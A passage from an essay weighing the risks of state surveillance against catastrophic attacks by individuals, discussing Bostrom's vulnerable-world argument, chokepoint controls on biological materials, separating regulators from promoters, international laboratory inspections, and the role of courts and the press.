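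But the calculation covers only one year. A surveillance state that adds a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year has a 64 per cent chance of causing one within fifty years, whether or not the discovery is ever made. Bostrom's reason for building it early is therefore strong only if the discovery is near, or if the system is much less dangerous while most of it is switched off. Critics also dispute the calculation's inputs. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want a global catastrophe, and questions whether technological development must continue.

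Tabarrok's argument works only if the surveillance state is very dangerous and defences improve quickly. If ten million people were capable of an attack, defences would have to make each attack about 65 times less likely to cause a catastrophe for an ordinary state to do as well as a surveillance state. That would be a very large improvement to expect from masks and vaccines, although a smaller one would be enough if the surveillance state were more dangerous than the table assumes. A growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Clancy describes, gives Tabarrok some support. In the model, faster growth raises the risk in each year but also makes people rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner, so they may face fewer dangerous years. Like Tabarrok's argument, this works only if the spending eventually makes people safer.

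Kemp's argument requires that the number of people able to carry out such an attack stays small and that the danger from large organisations is high. *Who Should We Fear More*, by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, supports him for now, because in its model a powerful perpetrator is the most likely. But as the number of steps in an attack falls, weaker attackers quickly become more likely than powerful ones.

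Montague (2023) interprets the same model as showing that amateurs collectively already pose most of the danger. But in their own summary, Sandberg and Nelson say only that this could happen if attacks became easier. Their model therefore supports Kemp's view of the present and Huemer's view of a possible future.

Market anarchists can win in the top row because there are so few attacks to stop. Further down, they need private arrangements that stop nearly as many attacks as a state would. With 10,000 able people, private firms that posed no danger of their own would have to stop more than 40 per cent of attacks to do better than the ordinary state. With 100,000 the figure is 85 per cent, and with ten million it is almost 90 per cent. The firms would also have to refrain from building such weapons themselves, and the territory would have to stay out of foreign states' control. An agency like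 Nozick's, which comes to dominate by protecting people, would count as a state here because it would bring dangers of its own.

### Authority over a few chokepoints

The middle positions try to limit the danger from the state itself while keeping its ability to stop attackers. If those limits cut the risk from the ordinary state from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent a year, having that state would be safer than having none once about 1,100 people were able to attack, instead of 5,600.

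One way to address both arguments is to give the state power over only a few materials, machines and services. Bostrom suggests starting with such measures, including better tracking of important biological equipment, stricter checks on customers and protection for whistleblowers. These reduce the danger from individuals but add little to the danger from the state, because a list of who bought a DNA synthesiser is not much use for suppressing an opposition party.

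Sandberg and Nelson's model gives a reason to expect that guarding one step of an attack can work. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits the attacker. Guards who keep one step very hard can therefore ignore most of the others, provided nobody finds a way around it. The best evidence is that controlling nuclear material has so far been enough to prevent attacks, even though outsiders could probably design a crude bomb. Biological weapons have no step that is as hard to avoid, and Bostrom warns that measures like these cover only some dangers, perhaps only for a time.

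Montague would have intelligence agencies look for the large research programmes needed to create an exceptionally dangerous pathogen, because such programmes leave visible traces. The agencies could then leave most people alone, and they could also look for programmes run by other governments. This approach would fail once a few people could do the work in a rented room.

An international body with a narrow remit could do part of this. According to *Preventing Catastrophic Bioterrorism*, NTI recommended one in 2021 to reduce the risk of accidents and deliberate misuse in the life sciences. The resulting Geneva foundation, IBBIS, opened in 2024 and develops standards and free tools for screening DNA orders. It can't compel anyone to use them, so it doesn't threaten anyone's freedom, but it also can't stop a supplier who ignores it.

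### Separating guards from builders

An organisation that runs a dangerous programme has reasons to overlook the programme's faults. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the army laboratory at Fort Detrick helped the FBI to analyse the powder. Bruce Ivins, who the FBI later came to believe had sent the letters, took part in that work.

Eyal sees a milder form of the problem in civilian science. Researchers whose careers depend on dangerous studies usually decide whether to stop them or withhold their results. He wants people from many other fields to take part in these decisions. But outsiders who know too little may ban useful research, including work that would help people survive a pandemic.

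The best evidence for separating regulation from promotion comes from nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated it until Congress split it up in 1974. Japan left its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, a parliamentary commission concluded that regulators had colluded with the power company and let it put off safety measures, and Japan created a separate regulator. Japan's experience is good evidence that combining the two jobs is dangerous, but it doesn't prove that separation works, because a tsunami set off the accident and separate regulators can also grow too close to an industry.

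Separation mainly reduces the danger of accidents, thefts and cover-ups. It offers much less protection against a government that has decided to use its weapons, because both organisations ultimately answer to the same leaders.

### Inspecting government laboratories

Foreign inspectors do not answer to those leaders. *The Urgent Need for an Overhaul of Global Biorisk Management* calls for an international institution that would register and track all maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous germs, and oversee the riskiest research. Registering and tracking the laboratories looks manageable, since researchers at King's College London and George Mason University counted 69 in 2023, including those planned or under construction. A register would not reveal secret laboratories, but it would make one harder to explain if somebody found it.

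In the mid-1990s, United Nations inspectors uncovered a secret germ programme in Iraq. They found that the country had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced germs for weapons, and it admitted more after a senior official defected the next month. The inspectors succeeded partly because they looked at purchases rather than relying on counting germs. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council had given the inspectors powers that no undefeated country has accepted for its germ laboratories.

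Governments have accepted strict inspection of chemical weapons. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. But Syria, which joined in 2013, gave an incomplete declaration and used sarin again in 2017. Chemical stocks are also much easier to count than germs. Still, the major powers let foreign inspectors into their own weapons plants for years, so their refusal to allow similar inspections for biological weapons is a choice.

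### Courts and the press

Courts and newspapers can make it harder for a state to turn its powers against its own people, but their record on surveillance is mixed. The National Security Agency collected the phone records of millions of people under an American law on business records that Congress had widened after 2001. A secret court repeatedly approved this from 2006. The public learned of it in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, broke the law by giving documents to journalists. An ordinary appeals court ruled only after the leak, in 2015, that the law had never allowed the collection, and Congress ended the programme that year.

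A government oversight board also looked for cases in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States, and found none. More surveillance can therefore add to the danger from the state without stopping more attackers, and nobody can find this out unless someone independent is allowed to investigate.

Democratic constitutions do not guarantee that governments will use surveillance with restraint. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites a European Parliament committee that documented many cases of democratic governments using spyware on their own citizens. In Poland, researchers found that someone had used spyware to hack the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the opposition's 2019 election campaign. After the government lost power in 2023, its successor reported that the security services had used the spyware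 on nearly 600 people. Voters could still remove that government, but they could not have done so if it had used its surveillance to win every election.

The press has also exposed weapons programmes. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died in Utah after the army tested a nerve agent nearby. The army denied responsibility at first, but reporters and members of Congress kept questioning it, and the scandal contributed to the review in which President Nixon gave up biological weapons. Soviet newspapers could not have questioned their government in this way after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979. Public scrutiny of this kind is weakest in the states that most need it, and other countries cannot provide it for them.
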